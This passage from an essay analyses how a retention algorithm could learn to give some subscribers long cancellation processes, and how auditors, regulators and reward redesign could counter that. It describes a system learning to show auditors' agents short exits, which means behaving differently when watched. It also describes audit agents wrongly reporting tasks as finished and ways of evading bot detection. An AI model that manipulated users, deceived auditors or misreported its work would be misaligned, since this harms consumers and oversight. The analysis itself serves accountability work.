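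This weighting matters when the probabilities differ between people. If the software gave the short exit mainly to phone viewers who seemed determined to leave, a simple comparison would mix the effect of the steps with differences between the people. If it never gave phone viewers the short exit, an auditor could not learn from the log how they would have responded to it. The auditor could therefore ask the company to keep giving the short exit to a few randomly chosen phone viewers. Doing this for 5 percent of them would cost the company in the invented example about $64 per 1,000 cancellation attempts, and it would make leaving easier for those viewers.

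The log should count the steps the company required, including those a person never reached. In the example, the software requires an average of 4.5 steps from easily deterred users and 2.0 from persistent ones. If the company counts only people who finished, the first figure falls to 3.2, because most easily deterred users who faced six steps dropped out.

A real company can't see who is easily deterred, so it would have to compare groups it can identify, such as people who earlier started to cancel but didn't finish, older people, or people using a second language. It can also list the subscribers who got the most steps and look for what they have in common.

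Gilbert and colleagues propose a document that would help outsiders interpret such logs. Their "Reward Reports" would record what feedback a system learns from, which performance measures its designers considered and why they chose the system's actions and rewards. The designers would update the report as they observed the system's behavior. For the streaming service, they would record that the software is allowed to choose a six-step exit and that everyone still paying after thirty days counts as a success. A careful reader could see from those two facts, before launch, that the software might learn to obstruct people, but would need the logs to find out whether it had.

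### Audits by people and by AI agents

Audits have found many subscriptions that are hard to cancel. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2023) documented how people join and leave popular news sites in four countries, and found several sites with intentional barriers, such as a compulsory phone call. *Dark patterns in subscription service cancellation processes* (Nembaware and Sousa, 2025) reviewed 28 academic and industry sources and identified obstruction, misdirection and sludge. An international network of consumer authorities examined 642 subscription sites and apps and found dark patterns on almost 76 percent of them (Tom's Guide, *Subscription services found to use 'dark patterns' to manipulate customers*). But an audit that records only one cancellation path per service can't show whether other subscribers get the same one.

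AI agents could make it cheap to record many paths through websites. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5 and sent it to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Californians have a right to ask these companies what data they hold about them. The agent followed each site's request process but stopped before submitting anything. It got through 81 percent of the processes, at an average cost of about $0.52 per site.

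The researchers compared the agent's judgements with people's on 100 of the sites. The agent was right 96.6 percent of the time about whether a site added unnecessary steps, but it found only 40.5 percent of the cases in which a site hid information. Requesting data differs from cancelling a subscription, but an audit of exits mainly needs to count steps, which is close to what the agent did best. At that price, auditing 150 paths would cost about $78, plus the subscriptions.

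The agent sometimes stopped early but recorded the process as finished. Its software reported finishing 95 percent of the processes on those 100 sites, but a stricter check lowered the figure to 87 percent. An agent that made the same mistake on a cancellation path would report too few steps. Sun and colleagues recommend using agents to flag suspicious sites for people to review. People are needed partly because deciding whether an identity check is excessive takes judgement. Even the two human annotators often disagreed until they had discussed their first 20 sites.

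An agent is less useful for predicting who will give up. For *SusBench* (2026), Guo, Wolfe and colleagues inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and compared five agents with 29 people. Both groups often fell for preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but usually resisted more obvious pressure, such as a button that shames people for declining. Agents might therefore stand in for people in tests of some tricks. But the researchers left out nagging, and an agent is a poor substitute for a person facing a fifth request to reconsider, because it doesn't get tired or distracted. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on a longer cancellation path, with several confirmation screens, a question about the reason for leaving and a password. An agent's success on such a path shows that the path can be completed, but nobody disputes that the six screens can be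 completed.

An agent's persistence could also distort the audit. In the invented example, anyone who completes the long exit costs the company $8. If auditors' agents always complete it, and the bandit's data include some sign of an automated browser, the bandit could learn to give those visitors the short exit. The auditors would then see only short exits, even though nobody at the company had tried to deceive them.

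Many sites block automated visitors, and a check of the home page may not reveal this. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) found that sites refused one automated browser on 0.2 percent of landing pages but 10.4 percent of the next five pages. Changing only the software library that controlled the browser reduced this increase from 10.1 percentage points to 1.8. Cancellation pages are usually deeper in a site than these. An auditor could use such methods to avoid detection, but Sun and colleagues chose not to disguise their agent, and security barriers caused about a quarter of its failures.

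Contracts are another obstacle. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among the companies whose terms of service restrict automated access. Auditors who worked inside consenting volunteers' accounts may be in a better position. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a federal appeals court in August 2026 lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent operating inside its users' accounts. However, lifting a preliminary injunction doesn't settle whether such access is lawful.

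### Who could demand the logs

Regulators are best placed to get the logs. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents before it sues, and the Amazon case shows how much internal records can reveal. The European Commission's new proposals would let it investigate widespread cross-border infringements itself, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

A subscriber in the EU or Britain can request her own personal data, which should include any log entry about her cancellation. She couldn't learn from that entry how other subscribers were treated, so a consumer group would have to collect many entries to compare. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, but not from a service that streams films it has licensed.

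In a brief for the DSA Observatory, Albert and colleagues argue that the law should shift the burden of proof to companies, because unfair practices may be hidden in a service's architecture. They quote a 2024 article by Micklitz and colleagues, who would require a trader to give "a meaningful explanation" and disclose relevant evidence once there is an indication of an unfair practice. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, BEUC similarly asks that businesses prove compliance when consumers signal potential misconduct.

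Much depends on what counts as an indication. A single complaint seems too little, since somebody will dislike almost any exit process. Six matched pairs that all differ in the same direction seem enough to require a company to open its logs. Under the ordinary burden of proof, missing logs mostly hurt the regulator. Reversing the burden would also give companies a reason to keep logs, because a company without them couldn't defend itself.

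In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer at the German e-commerce association bevh, objects that the Commission's proposal would make traders prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable customers. She says it is completely unclear how they could know this with enough certainty. Her objection carries less weight for exit processes, because a company can report how many steps it gave each group of customers without deciding which individuals are vulnerable.

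Other objections concern cost. Svenskt Näringsliv warns of disproportionate burdens on business in *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, and in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, Peters (2026) puts forward the technology industry's complaint about duplication. A company with the same exit process for every user would have little to document, so most of the extra work would fall on companies that choose to personalize theirs.

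A harder objection to answer is that no company can prove its cancellation process treats every possible group fairly. If an auditor compares 100 groups using the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will appear to be treated differently by chance alone. A law that put the burden of proof on companies would therefore have to specify which comparisons are enough.

### What each remedy would change

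The learned policy in the invented example depends on a long cancellation process that the system can choose, a user characteristic that is more common among people who give up on cancelling, and a reward that counts those people as successes. A remedy can remove any of these. The table gives the results per 1,000 people who click "cancel", using further invented numbers explained below.

| Remedy | Who gets extra steps | People who stay only because of them | Company's earnings |
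|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 people get six steps | 90 | $2,964 |
| Delete device data | 320 people get six steps | 83 | $2,512 |
| Allow at most one extra step | 300 people get two steps | 26 | $2,057 |
| Reward only stays followed by use | Nobody | 0 | $1,680 |
| One short exit for everyone | Nobody | 0 | $1,680 |

The simplest remedy is to remove long cancellation processes from the options the software can choose from. It could still choose which offer each person sees, as long as she could decline it and cancel with one click. ECC-Net, a network of European consumer centres, wants people to be able to end any online subscription in no more than two or three clicks. If everyone had the same cancellation process, a regulator could also count the steps with one test account.

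This remedy costs the company $1,284 per 1,000 people, or 43 percent of what it earns from them. If each person who accepts a discount is worth $20 to the company, it would need about 64 more acceptances per 1,000 to recover the full loss. The offers on Apple's cancellation page kept an average of 55 more people per 1,000, though for different products, so offers could make the loss smaller than the table implies.

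People who like tailored offers would lose little. Someone who would have refused the first discount but accepted a better one on the next screen might not get the better one, unless the company showed it first. The company would also have to keep the position and appearance of the cancel button the same, or the software could learn to make the button harder to find.

### Removing facts about the user

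Deleting a suspicious fact often achieves less, because another can replace it. Suppose the company removes device data, but the software still has data on whether people usually watch in short sessions. Sixty percent of easily deterred users do, compared with 25 percent of persistent ones. Among 1,000 people who click "cancel", that makes 120 easily deterred users and 200 persistent ones. Easily deterred users make up 37.5 percent of these 320 people, well above the 23 percent at which the long exit becomes worthwhile, so the software gives all 320 the long exit.

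Deleting the device data reduces the company's earnings, but 20 more people get six screens, and the number who stay only because of the screens barely falls. The system then relies on a weaker proxy, which mostly shifts the burden onto persistent users.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to find the facts a system has an incentive to observe. One of its examples is software that screens job applicants, where we may not want the software to use ethnicity. For a system that controls how users leave a service, the diagram would probably include many facts, since almost anything that helps predict how someone responds to extra steps is worth observing.

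A company could remove every fact about its users and stop personalizing. BEUC wants apps and websites not to personalize content by default, but to let people choose personalized offers. This would end personalized sludge for everyone who left the setting off, but it wouldn't guarantee a short exit process, since a company that has to treat everyone alike may still choose a long one if it loses little by annoying people. Removing facts can also make auditing harder, because a company that has deleted people's ages can't check whether older people get more steps.

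### Changing the reward

A company could count someone as retained only if she uses the service afterwards. In the invented example, about 122 of the 300 phone viewers stay after the long exit, and about 90 of them would have left after the short one. Suppose half of those 90 never open the service in the following month, while everyone else who stays does. If the company assigns no value to those who don't open it, the average value of a person who stays after the long exit falls from $30 to about $18.80. The long exit pays off for phone viewers only when that average is at least about $19.40, so the software gives them the short one.

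The remedy works here only if at least 47 percent of the people the exit obstructs stop using the service. The share was about half in Miller and colleagues' small group of newspaper readers, but it might be lower at a streaming service, because people who wanted to leave may still watch occasionally. The software could also learn to choose an exit that ends with a link to a new episode, since one click would make an unwanted subscription count as a success.

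Use is a poor measure of value for some products. Someone may value insurance or a backup service for years without using it. A viewer who keeps paying through the summer for a series that returns in autumn would count as a failure, and the software would have less reason to offer her a discount she might welcome.

Complaints are a weaker signal because they come mostly from people who finish the long exit, as Luguri and Strahilevitz's results suggest. Penalizing complaints therefore raises c, the cost of each completed long exit. In the invented example, c would have to rise from $8 to about $15 before the software stopped giving phone viewers the long exit.

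A better proxy for who will give up would require an even larger penalty, because fewer of the people given the long exit would finish and complain. About 71 percent of people making a second attempt to cancel were easily deterred, and c would have to exceed about $28 before the software gave this group the short exit. If the software could identify easily deterred users with certainty, c would have to exceed about $62.

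### Limits and reviews

A company could also bar the software from adding more than one step to the shortest exit. Phone viewers in the example would then get two steps instead of six. If each extra step adds $1.60 to the cost of a completed exit, the software would still give them the second step, but the number of people who stay only because of extra steps would fall from 90 to 26.

Such a limit also needs a maximum, or the company could comply by giving everyone six steps. It needs a definition of a step too, since a phone call takes longer than a click. A chatbot is especially hard to limit because it can delay someone with a question that looks like help. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to discourage people in a similar way after the researchers filtered its training data. The company would need an exception for identity checks when there was a real risk of fraud.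 Users could still get tailored offers, but a limit of one extra step would rule out a series of them.

Reviewing the policy by group could reveal when one of the other remedies has failed, though it would not remove any of the conditions for personalized friction. Before each release and regularly afterwards, reviewers would compare how many steps each group was given, how many people stopped partway and how many later used the service, since retention alone would mislead them. The reviews would take staff time and might require the company to keep sensitive data. They would not harm users unless the company withdrew good offers because it worried about groups receiving them at different rates.

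### Removing the incentive to make people give up

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more fundamental change to training. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system to pursue its reward only through effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action a, they calculate

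U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part and Z_ā is what Z would have been after a default action ā. The system can still affect Z, but gains no reward from doing so.

In one of their examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking a long route and 10 for a short one, but someone is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent with the new objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short route, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route.

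For exits, the delicate part would be whether a subscriber gives up, and the default action would be the short exit. The software would score the long exit as if phone viewers gave up no more often than they do after the short one. The long exit would then earn 30 × 0.104 − 8 × 0.896, or −$4.05 per person, against $3.12 for the short exit, so the software wouldn't choose it. The software could still earn a reward from discounts that people wanted, so users would keep their tailored offers. In this example, the company would again give up the $1,284 it had gained from obstruction.

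Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate but allowing the system to build users' loyalty. The new objective slowed the shift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. Preferences still shifted, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

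This side effect would be a serious problem for exits. The method is safe only if a system that isn't trying to influence the delicate part is unlikely to harm it. A six-screen exit tires people whatever the software is trying to do. If that exit contained a very popular offer, the software might choose it for the offer, and some people would still give up on leaving.

The company would also have to know who had given up on canceling, though it can see only that someone stopped at the fourth screen. It could count people as retained only if they clicked "keep my subscription", which would have excluded those who abandoned Amazon's Iliad process without clicking such a button. But a tired person might click it just to finish, so the button would need to be no easier to use than the one for leaving.

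Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one time step, although researchers can estimate them in simulations or with further assumptions. This problem affects software that chooses each screen of an exit separately, but not a bandit that chooses the whole exit at once.

Someone must also draw the causal diagram and decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If a reminder about her favourite programme makes the woman hesitate, the company would have to decide whether the reminder persuaded her or wore her down. The retention team would have an interest in calling it persuasion.
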